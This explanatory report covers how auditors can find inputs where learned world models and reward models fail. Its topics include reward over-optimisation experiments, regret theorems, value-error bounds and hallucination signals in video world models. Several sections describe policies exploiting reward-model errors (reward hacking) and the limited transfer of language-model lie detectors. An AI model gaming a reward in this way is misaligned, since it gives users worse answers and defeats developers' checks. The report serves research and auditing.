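# Identifying input regions where learned world models and reward models are unreliable

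## What are world models and reward models, and what does it mean for one to be unreliable?

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the current one and an action. A reward model is a learned model that scores a behaviour, an outcome or an answer as a stand-in for human judgement or a true objective. Engineers can use a world model to try out a robot's behaviour without running the robot, and a company can use a reward model to grade millions of chatbot answers without paying people to read them. Both kinds of model are accurate on some inputs and wrong on others, so an auditor who wants to know how far to trust one has to find out which inputs it gets wrong.

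### World models

The idea of a world model predates modern machine learning. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces early versions to control theory and to the cognitive science of the 1960s, when researchers proposed that mental simulation and planning rely on internal models. The current revival draws on video generation and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

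A world model for a robot arm might receive a camera frame showing a small cube on a table, along with a short sequence of arm commands, and generate the frames that should follow. Each input therefore combines a state with one or more actions, and the same camera frame can be easy to predict from under one command and hard under another. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) gives a nearly identical example, in which tiny differences in how the gripper approaches from the same starting frame decide whether it grasps the cube, misses it or pushes it away. A model that always shows a clean grasp produces convincing video, but its predictions are wrong whenever the gripper would miss or push the cube. Hou and colleagues therefore count a generator of plausible video as a world model only if it also captures how the future changes with the robot's actions.

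Some world models work on a compact numerical description of the scene, and others work directly on video. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that video models still sometimes show objects appearing, vanishing or deforming in ways that violate physics.

The policy is the system that chooses the actions. To test a policy inside a world model, engineers give it a starting frame and let it choose some actions. The world model predicts the frames that follow, and the policy uses the last predicted frame to choose its next actions. A chain of predictions like this, in which each predicted state becomes the input to the next step, is called a rollout. The policy receives no real observations after the starting frame, so an early mistake in predicting where the cube went also changes the policy's later actions. Engineers accept this because the alternative is a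 staffed station of real robots, which Mei and colleagues describe as notably expensive in hardware and labour.

### Reward models

A chatbot's reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs one number. Suppose the prompt asks for the boiling point of water on the summit of Everest. One answer gives about 70 °C and explains that the air pressure is low, while another gives 100 °C. A good reward model scores the first answer higher.

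*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward models into three families. The most direct family puts a small scoring layer on top of a language model. The second has a language model judge the answers in text and uses the probability of its verdict as the score. The third takes the score from a policy trained on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

People find it hard to give an answer a consistent grade and much easier to say which of two answers is better, so the training data usually consist of pairs with a human's choice marked. The Bradley-Terry formula connects those choices to scores. If the model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

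P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the first Everest answer scores 2.0 and the second scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose get high probabilities. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 0.82. A single score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own, so an auditor usually has to check this kind of model on pairs.

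In chatbot training, the policy is the language model that writes the answers, and developers adjust it until its answers score highly. This adjustment also moves the policy towards inputs that the reward model scores incorrectly.

### The region of validity

To call a prediction wrong, an auditor needs something to compare it with. This reference outcome may be a real trial, a trusted simulator or a careful human judgement. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on input x, y(x) for the reference outcome, and d for some measure of the distance between them. The region of validity is then the set of inputs on which the distance is at most a tolerance ε:

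V = { x : d(f(x), y(x)) ≤ ε }

Roboticists already use a version of this. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2024) defines a "model precondition" as the states and actions for which the model's predicted next state is within a set distance of the real one. The planner rejects any step outside the precondition. Because the true distance is unknown until the robot has acted, the method estimates it from earlier trials. In practice, any map of V is a similar estimate.

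V is not a fixed property of the model. Suppose an auditor checks a robot-arm model against real trials on four inputs and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Pixels clearly wrong, next frame | Cube position error, next frame | Cube position error, 20 frames on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves through empty air | 1% | 0 mm | 1 mm |
| Same, but the arm casts a shadow | 30% | 0 mm | 1 mm |
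| Gripper pushes the middle of the cube | 1% | 2 mm | 15 mm |
| Gripper pushes a corner of the cube | 2% | 8 mm | 60 mm |

If error is measured in pixels with a tolerance of 5%, the model is valid for every input except the shadow case. If error is measured by the cube's position with a tolerance of 5 mm, the model is valid for the shadow case but not for the corner push. With a tolerance of 10 mm, it is valid for all four inputs, but if it must predict 20 frames ahead at that tolerance, it is invalid for both pushes. The right settings depend on what the model is used for. An error of 15 mm may do no harm if the job is to clear the cube off one half of the table, but an error of 2 mm may be too large if the job is to fit the cube into a tight slot.

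The choice of error measure matters as much with real models. *Learning What Actions Change* compares several world models on a two-armed robot called ALOHA-2, using image quality and the correlation between policies' success rates in the world model and on the real robot. DreamDojo had much better video than Ctrl-World (183 against 396 on a standard distance between real and generated video, where lower is better), but a lower correlation with real success (0.325 against 0.399). A new training method then raised DreamDojo's correlation to 0.490, while its video distance worsened slightly to 188. These averages over a whole test set don't identify which inputs fail, but they show that an auditor who used image quality to decide where a model is reliable could approve the wrong model for testing policies. The paper also shows the effect of horizon. In simulation, every model scored worse on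 all three image measures when it had to build on its own predictions than when it predicted a single short window.

In *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022) have their robot estimate the size of a model's error rather than a simple pass or fail, so the same estimates can be used for tasks that tolerate different amounts of error. They penalise underestimates of the error more than overestimates, because an overestimate only makes the planner too cautious, while an underestimate can lead the robot to follow a plan that fails.

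The same applies to reward models. Suppose 95 of 100 careful readers prefer the first Everest answer, and the model gives that preference a probability of 0.82. If the error is the gap between the two probabilities, 0.13, the pair is valid at a tolerance of 0.15 and invalid at 0.10. If an error means failing to pick the answer most readers prefer, the model makes no error. Picking the better of two answers requires only their order, but training a policy on the scores may also depend on how far apart they are. Zang and colleagues measure how far a reward model's confidence falls when someone alters its inputs. They also let the user decide how large a fall is acceptable, and offer no universal default.

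### Four causes of error

The simplest cause is too little data. No dataset contains every state and action, and a reward model's training pairs may include very few legal questions or very little Swahili. Adding data of the missing kind reduces this error. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data or knowledge epistemic, to distinguish it from randomness in the environment. Even a perfect model of a truly random process can only give the right odds, so a wrong prediction on one trial doesn't mean the model is faulty.

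A model can also be too simple for its task, in which case more data does not help. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) tested this on Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar. They trained world models of four sizes and used each to help a learning program look a few steps ahead. Models with 64 or 128 hidden units could speed up learning. Models with 4 or 16 hidden units could not represent the motion accurately, however much data they were trained on, and using them badly harmed learning.

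Sometimes the input omits information that determines the outcome. In one 2024 experiment by LaGrassa and colleagues, a real robot watered a potted plant. The recorded state included the position of the pot but not of the branches, which could move, so two pours with identical inputs could end differently. This variation looks random given the recorded state, although a camera on the leaves might make much of it predictable. A reward model that scores code from its text alone has the same problem when the score should reflect whether the code runs.

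The last cause is wrong or inconsistent labels, which the Bradley-Terry formula helps separate into two cases. If everyone prefers A but one label in five is flipped by accident, a model that fits the labels predicts a probability of 0.8 when it should be near 1. This shrinks the gap between the scores but keeps their order. If hurried annotators reliably choose the longer answer even when it is false, the order itself is wrong, and more labels from the same people reinforce the error. World models get bad labels from bad sensor data. In LaGrassa and Kroemer's work, when the robot's own arm blocked the camera's view of a rod in its gripper, the system reused the rod's last recorded position, even though these heavy rods could rotate in the grip. They judged this good enough for their tasks because the most variable skills did not end with an object in the gripper.

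Several causes can act at once, and the size of an error does not reveal which one produced it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Coverage is how densely the training data fill a part of the input space. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained or tested on. A model can be accurate where coverage is low and inaccurate where it is high, so coverage alone does not determine reliability. Some planners are designed to stay close to the training data on the assumption that the model is unreliable elsewhere, but LaGrassa and Kroemer object that closeness to the training data does not always capture accuracy on a real robot.

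A model can make good predictions even on unfamiliar inputs. In a simulated version of the plant-watering task, LaGrassa and colleagues used a neural network trained with no plant present and with a wider pouring container, so every pour in the new scene was unlike its training data. Pours from above the leaves mostly did not go as predicted, but the plant made little difference to pours from below them, and the robot could get all the water into the pot that way. Ruling out every unfamiliar input would have excluded the pours from below, where the model worked.

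A model can also predict badly on familiar inputs. Abbas and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 points from the wavy curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), which densely covered the interval from x = −1 to x = 2. The smaller networks still failed to follow the curve within that interval because they were too simple to fit its bends. Similarly, when annotators favour long answers, a reward model's scores can be wrong even on the most common kind of question in its training data.

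In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that during a rollout, some world models drift towards states that were common in training while their predictions depart further from the real environment. This is a problem for any warning signal based on familiarity.

### What an auditor has access to

How much of this an auditor can check depends on what the developer shares. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapts terms from software testing to describe the levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). White-box access provides the weights and all the activations, and lets the auditor retrain the model. Training data, source code and documentation count as "outside-the-box" access,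 which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats as separate from the other three levels, each of which includes the one before it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data, so an auditor with every weight may still be unable to tell which inputs were common in training. Time also limits what auditors can check. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get days when they might want weeks.

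How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit while varying access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Internal access hardly helped to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, and more queries helped much more. But internal access helped a great deal in detecting lies by language models. The lie detectors' scores measure how often a lie ranks above an honest reply, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. A detector with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access reached 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer reached 0.92. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from that first layer. But even with full access and the most data, detectors that averaged 0.99 on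 the kind of lie they had trained on fell to 0.67 on new kinds. None of these tasks is a search for unreliable regions in a world model or reward model, so the numbers do not carry over directly. The drop on new kinds of lie is still a reason to be cautious about any detector trained on failures already found.

The ability to run real trials, which these categories leave out, may be the most valuable resource for a world model. Queries alone can reveal that the model predicts a cube vanishing in mid-air, but they cannot show how far a plausible prediction is from what the real cube would have done. Real trials are slow, however, and can make a mess. In the real plant-watering experiment, each training pour took about three minutes to set up, plan and execute, and a bad one could spill water over the workspace. For a reward model, the equivalent is a panel of careful human judges, which is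 the expense the reward model was built to avoid.

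## Why does a low average error not show where a model can be trusted?

Because reference outcomes are hard to obtain, developers usually collect one batch, hold it back from training and report the model's average error on it. That average applies only to the distribution of inputs the batch came from. Using the model to train or select a policy shifts the distribution towards inputs the model scores highly, and some of these score highly only because the model is wrong about them.

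Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of a chatbot's answers exactly right and overrates the other 0.1% by 10 points, on a scale where good and bad answers normally differ by a point or two. Its average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points, which few people would notice. If a developer then uses best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n independent answers and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. The chance that at least one of the n answers is overrated is 1 − 0.999^n. An overrated answer will outscore all the correctly scored ones, so this is also the chance that the user receives an overrated answer.

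| n | Chance that the chosen answer is overrated | Average error on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 |

The reward model is the same in every row. A random test can also miss the region's errors, because a set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of including none from the region. The measured error would then be zero.

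The direction of the error matters too. If the model underrated those answers by 10 points, the average error would still be 0.01, but best-of-n would almost never choose them. The user would lose at most an occasional good answer.

### What a low training error guarantees

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Lukas summarised *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper with five co-authors that treats this problem mathematically. The paper measures the harm done by a bad reward model as regret. Write J(π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Then

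regret(π) = (best possible J − J(π)) / (best possible J − worst possible J)

A regret of 0 means that no policy does better, and a regret of 1 means that none does worse.

The training data come from a distribution D over state-action pairs. The reward model's error is its average distance from the true reward under D, as a fraction of the true reward's range, and training reduces this error to at most ε. The policy is then assumed to be optimal for the learned reward. D is called safe if every reward model that meets the error limit leads to a policy with regret below a chosen level L. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low error but its optimal policy has high regret.

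One of their results is that a small enough ε makes D safe if D gives every state-action pair a nonzero probability. But the ε their formula requires shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest pair. With a million equally common pairs and L = 0.1, the formula allows an average error of at most about 0.00000007, and they show that the formula's bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

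For any fixed ε, the guarantee fails whenever some bad policy stays within a region whose probability under D is below ε. Suppose a reward model gives the maximum reward to every pair in that region and is correct everywhere else. No single error can exceed the full range of the true reward, so the average error stays below ε. But the bad policy collects the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal for the learned reward. If at least 1/ε bad policies visit separate regions, no choice of training data is safe, because the regions' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one region must be rare enough for the guarantee to fail.

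Lukas argues that chatbots are likely to meet this condition because a harmful answer can take very many forms. For example, it could have a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers hardly ever appear in training data, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its training error.

Developers' usual defence is regularisation. They subtract a penalty from the score as the policy moves away from a trusted reference policy, which is normally the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The standard penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. If the data cover every pair and the reward model is accurate enough, penalised training produces a policy with lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice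 under the penalty.

The penalty does not remove the mismatch. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer one time in a million. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is about 1.4. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model overrates this answer by 10, the error easily outweighs the penalty, yet it adds only 0.00001 to the average error. Making the answer a thousand times rarer raises the penalty by only 0.7 and cuts the error's contribution to the average a thousandfold. The team proves a version of this for the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences. Even when the reward model predicts those preferences accurately on the reference policy's answers, the penalised policy can have high regret if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

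These are worst-case results. The team calls a dataset unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case and calls the results weak evidence about current methods. The team also found an exact test for whether a dataset is safe when there is no penalty, but it requires the true reward, which an auditor doesn't have. The theorems show that a low error cannot guarantee a good policy, but they don't show how often real training goes wrong.

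### Experiments on over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a chatbot against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

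The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the team warned that this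 might depend on their training settings.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and with n = 30,000 the top-scoring answer was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored a pothole higher than the correct answer, a sponge. The gold model is a learned model with errors of its own, and the experiment measures distance from that model rather than from human judgement.

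Random noise in the proxy score would not explain the fall in true score. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then picking answers with higher proxy scores still raises the expected true score, though by less than the proxy score rises. If the noise and the true score have equal variance, a gain of 2 points in proxy score brings an expected gain of 1 point in true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data, on which the proxy score no longer tracks quality. They give a possible example in which longer answers are better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

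*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall in true reward with only five possible outputs. The proxy overrates two outputs that are poor and initially rare. Light optimisation raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 because the proxy rates some of the better outputs correctly. Stronger optimisation shifts probability to the two overrated outputs, and the true reward drops to 0.40.

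If rare, overrated inputs are the problem, errors on the answers with the highest true reward should matter more than errors elsewhere. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tests this by distorting a known reward in several artificial ways. When the distortion affected high-reward answers, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at small KL divergences but collapsed at larger ones. Confusing terrible answers with bad ones raises a reward model's average error, but an optimised policy rarely gives either.

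The pattern has continued with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two stories is better. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their verdicts were compared with those of a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. The policy, the model that writes the stories, repeatedly produced new pairs, and training moved it towards the story the judge preferred. One 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned in text before its verdict, agreed with the gold model on 60.0% of test pairs before special training and 83.2% after it. The policy that learned from the 83.2% judge climbed to 803 on a chess-style rating scale, as scored by the gold model, but by the last measured step it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the 60.0% judge.

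Judges that reasoned first also had higher test accuracy, at every size, than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model agreed with 79% of held-out Reddit votes on human stories, but Raychev and colleagues had no human ratings of the policies' stories, and a small check with a different learned judge was inconclusive, so some of the fall from 803 to 501 could be the gold model's error. The comparison is still a reason not to rank reward models by test accuracy alone.

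*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which affect reinforcement learning, so a single accuracy figure can't show that a reward model will work well for both uses.

More comparison data raises the gold score that a proxy can reach, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let each choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score that a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number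 of comparisons. In the idealised form of this law, doubling the gain achieved with 100 comparisons would take 100 million comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory also implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In their experiments, they reweighted or selected answers from a fixed chatbot and did not train a policy.

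Collecting new labels where the policy has moved seems to help more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers and retraining the reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best results came from keeping the data from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Nothing they tried removed over-optimisation completely, and policies that continued from an over-optimised version were hard to recover. Their models were small and old, with at most 410 million parameters apart from the gold model.

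The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### From one-step errors to value errors in a world model

A world model can mislead a planner in a similar way. Suppose the reward for each step is known and lies between 0 and 1, and only the predictions of the next state are imperfect. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected total discounted reward from following a policy starting at s. With discount factor γ, it is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

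Let P be the true probabilities of the next state and P̂ the model's, and let V and V̂ be the values that the same policy has under each. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event, and ε is the largest such distance over all states and actions. The reward for the current step is the same in both worlds, so it cancels, and the difference in value splits into two parts:

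V(s) − V̂(s) = γ E[Σ (P − P̂) V] + γ E[Σ P̂ (V − V̂)]

The sums run over next states, and E averages over the policy's actions. The first part is the harm from one wrong prediction. The model misplaces at most ε of the probability, and moving probability from one state to another changes the value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this part is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second part is the same value error one step later. If Δ is the largest value error in any state, then

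Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100. A model that misplaces at most a thousandth of the probability in each step could still misjudge a policy's value by almost 10% of the scale. With the shorter horizon of γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.09 out of 10, or about 1%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth with the horizon as the reason some methods limit rollouts in a learned model to fewer than 10 steps.

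The bound is somewhat loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation lets the model misplace a fresh ε of the probability at every step, as if none of it had already gone astray. They correct this and get

Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is 9.0 for the same numbers. At ε = 0.02 the difference is much larger: the usual bound is 198, which is useless on a scale of 100, and theirs is 66. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because they also construct a case that reaches it. In the true environment, a state with reward 1 lasts forever, while in the model it leaks with probability ε at each step into a state with reward 0 that also lasts forever. Few real errors are so damaging. A model that misplaces a shadow can have a large total variation distance and no value error at all.

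A planner, however, searches for the policy with the highest value in the model rather than evaluating one fixed policy. It may choose a policy whose value the model overestimates because the model underestimates the value of the best policy. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss can be up to twice the value error, or about 18 points here.

The larger problem for an auditor is that ε is a maximum over all inputs. Suppose a robot-arm model is perfect except when the gripper pushes a corner of a cube, where its predictions are entirely wrong. Then ε = 1 and the bound is 9,900, even for a policy that never touches a corner. If corner pushes make up 0.1% of the test data, the average error is 0.001. Using that average in place of ε would give a misleadingly low 9.9 for a policy that only pushes corners.

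A more useful version of the bound weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. A policy that never pushes a corner then has a bound of zero, and one that does so on one step in 10,000 has a bound of about 2. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead adds up the errors along the policy's path through the real environment, which an auditor can't know without running the robot. Listing the visits in the model takes only computing time, although measuring the error at each one still takes real trials. An auditor limited to 50 trials would therefore learn more about a particular policy by testing the states and actions it visits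 most in the model than by testing random ones from the training data.

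## Can a world model's own signals show where its predictions fail?

An auditor with time for 50 real trials can check 50 inputs and has to estimate the world model's error on all the others. Researchers have looked for a warning signal that takes only computing time, can be calculated without a reference outcome, and is higher on inputs where the prediction is wrong.

### Disagreement between models

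The best-known signal is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several networks, often about five, on different resamplings of the same data and measure how far apart their predictions are. The networks make similar predictions where training data is plentiful, because they fit the same examples, but their predictions spread out where data is sparse and constrains them less.

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, used disagreement to decide how long a rollout should run. Each network in their ensemble predicts a normal distribution for the next state. The width of the distribution is that network's estimate of the randomness in the environment, while the gap between different networks' distributions measures epistemic uncertainty. Their formula compares every pair of networks and averages the results. For two networks that predict a single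 quantity with the same standard deviation σ and with means δ apart, it reduces to

disagreement = δ² / (8σ²)

Suppose two networks predict where a pushed cube will end up, and their means are 10 mm apart. The disagreement is 3.1 if both predict a standard deviation of 2 mm, but only 0.125 if both predict a standard deviation of 10 mm, because a 10 mm gap means little when the cube's motion is that random.

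The leading earlier method, from Janner and colleagues in 2019, lengthened all rollouts gradually during training, as if the model were improving equally everywhere. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead start each rollout from a recorded real state and stop it when the disagreement reaches a threshold. Rollouts can then be long in some parts of the state space and end after a step or two in others. They reported that policies on MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated robots, needed less data and performed better than with earlier methods of this kind.

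The states below the threshold form an estimated region of validity. According to the mathematical argument behind it, the model can overstate a policy's return by only a limited amount while a rollout stays where the true one-step error is small. Computing that error requires the real environment, so the method uses disagreement between the networks instead. This substitution relies on the paper's stated assumption that each network can represent the environment accurately. Networks that share a flaw can agree on a wrong prediction.

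In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of small predictors to approximate a "knowledge boundary" within which the world model is reliable. They reward the policy for exploring where the predictors disagree and remove unreliable rollouts from its training. They report better results than earlier methods in a driving simulator, Atari games and other benchmarks. These results are only indirect evidence that the boundary is accurate, because the exploration reward could improve a policy even if the boundary misclassified many inputs.

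### Signals from a single model

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for signals that a single video model already produces. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks such as walking, moving objects and playing arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

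The model has an encoder that compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics model that predicts the next code from the past codes and an action, and a decoder that turns the predicted code back into a frame. The dynamics model starts each prediction from random noise and refines it over several small steps.

Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but does not match what really happens, and they describe three kinds:

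- Perceptual hallucination occurs before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from the training data. Every later prediction is then about the wrong maze.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among different examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring actions.
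- In scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout reaches a physically implausible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Each signal was designed for one stage of the model. The round-trip residual is the distance between the predicted code and the code obtained by decoding it into a frame and encoding that frame again. The code for a realistic frame should come back almost unchanged. Flow instability is how much the estimate of the finished code still changes during the later refinement steps. Variance across seeds is the spread of the model's predictions when it starts from different random noise but is given the same past and action. Even a perfect model of a coin toss would give different results from different seeds, so this variance isolates epistemic uncertainty only when the environment is close to deterministic.

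All three signals also rise when a lot is moving in the scene. Hansen and Wang correct for this by dividing each signal by m, the typical change in the code from one step to the next. Suppose a fast arcade game has a residual of 0.6 and an m of 0.3, while a slow robot-arm task has a residual of 0.2 and an m of 0.05. The game has the higher raw residual, but after correction the arm's is higher, at 4 compared with 2. In their tests, m is an average for the whole task, so the correction changes how tasks compare but not how inputs rank within a task.

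Hansen and Wang then compared the corrected signals with the error of 9,000 rollouts, each 24 frames long. They scored each rollout by how much closer it came to the true video than a baseline that repeats the last real frame. All three signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, meaning that higher signals went with worse rollouts. The test sequences were not in the model's training data, but they came from the same 200 tasks. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the result holds for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of the scene.

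They also used AUROC to measure how well several quantities separate failures from successes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher value than a randomly chosen success, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | Model ignores actions | Rollout no better than repeating a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
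| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone does almost as well as the three signals in the right-hand column. In a nearly still scene, repeating the last frame is almost perfect, which is hard to improve on even with a good model. Every signal is also large in those scenes because it is divided by a small m. Part of the 0.80 correlation may therefore reflect how still the scenes are. The signals have a clearer advantage over scene motion in finding models that ignore actions.

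These scores also depend on differences between tasks. The number of training frames is the same for every input in a task, so it could not score above chance if the test only compared inputs within a task. The 9,000 rollouts average 45 per task, and a signal that only separated hard tasks from easy ones could still correlate strongly with error across all of them. Hansen and Wang map the residual within four tasks and show that it is highest near the edge of the states covered by the training data. An auditor of a robot-arm model would want the correlation for that specific arm and task.

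### Is hallucination a shortage of data?

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination come from low coverage. They tested this by changing the training data.

Every training task had 260 episodes, but episodes lasted from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained the model for another 30,000 steps per stage, sampling equally from every task. Rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels on average, or roughly 18% less squared error. The predictions also became more sensitive to actions, and all three signals fell. These gains are relative to the base model, so some of them may come from the extra training rather than the equal sampling.

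Resampling made no useful difference on the ten unseen tasks because it cannot add information missing from the dataset. Hansen and Wang therefore collected 50 new episodes for each of those tasks and retrained the model. They compared several ways of choosing actions during collection. In one, the world model predicted the results of candidate action sequences over 32 steps, and the simulator ran the sequence with the highest round-trip residual. A planner then used each retrained model to attempt the tasks.

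| New data | Rollout quality against repeating a frame (dB) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the residual | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

New data removed most of the error, and most of the improvement came from retraining the encoder and decoder. When Hansen and Wang left those unchanged and retrained only the dynamics model on the random actions, rollout quality stayed at −11.29. So the main fault on new tasks was perceptual, and the model was predicting what would happen in scenes it had already represented incorrectly.

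The evidence for using the residual to choose the data is weaker. Choosing data this way improved rollout quality by only 0.34 decibels more than random actions did. The gain in planning was larger, but each planning score averages three episodes per task. Data collected with random actions or no movement improved the video by more than 13 decibels but lowered the planning score below that of the model with no new data. Hansen and Wang suggest that the planner mainly needs accuracy in the narrow range of states leading to a goal, which random actions may not cover.

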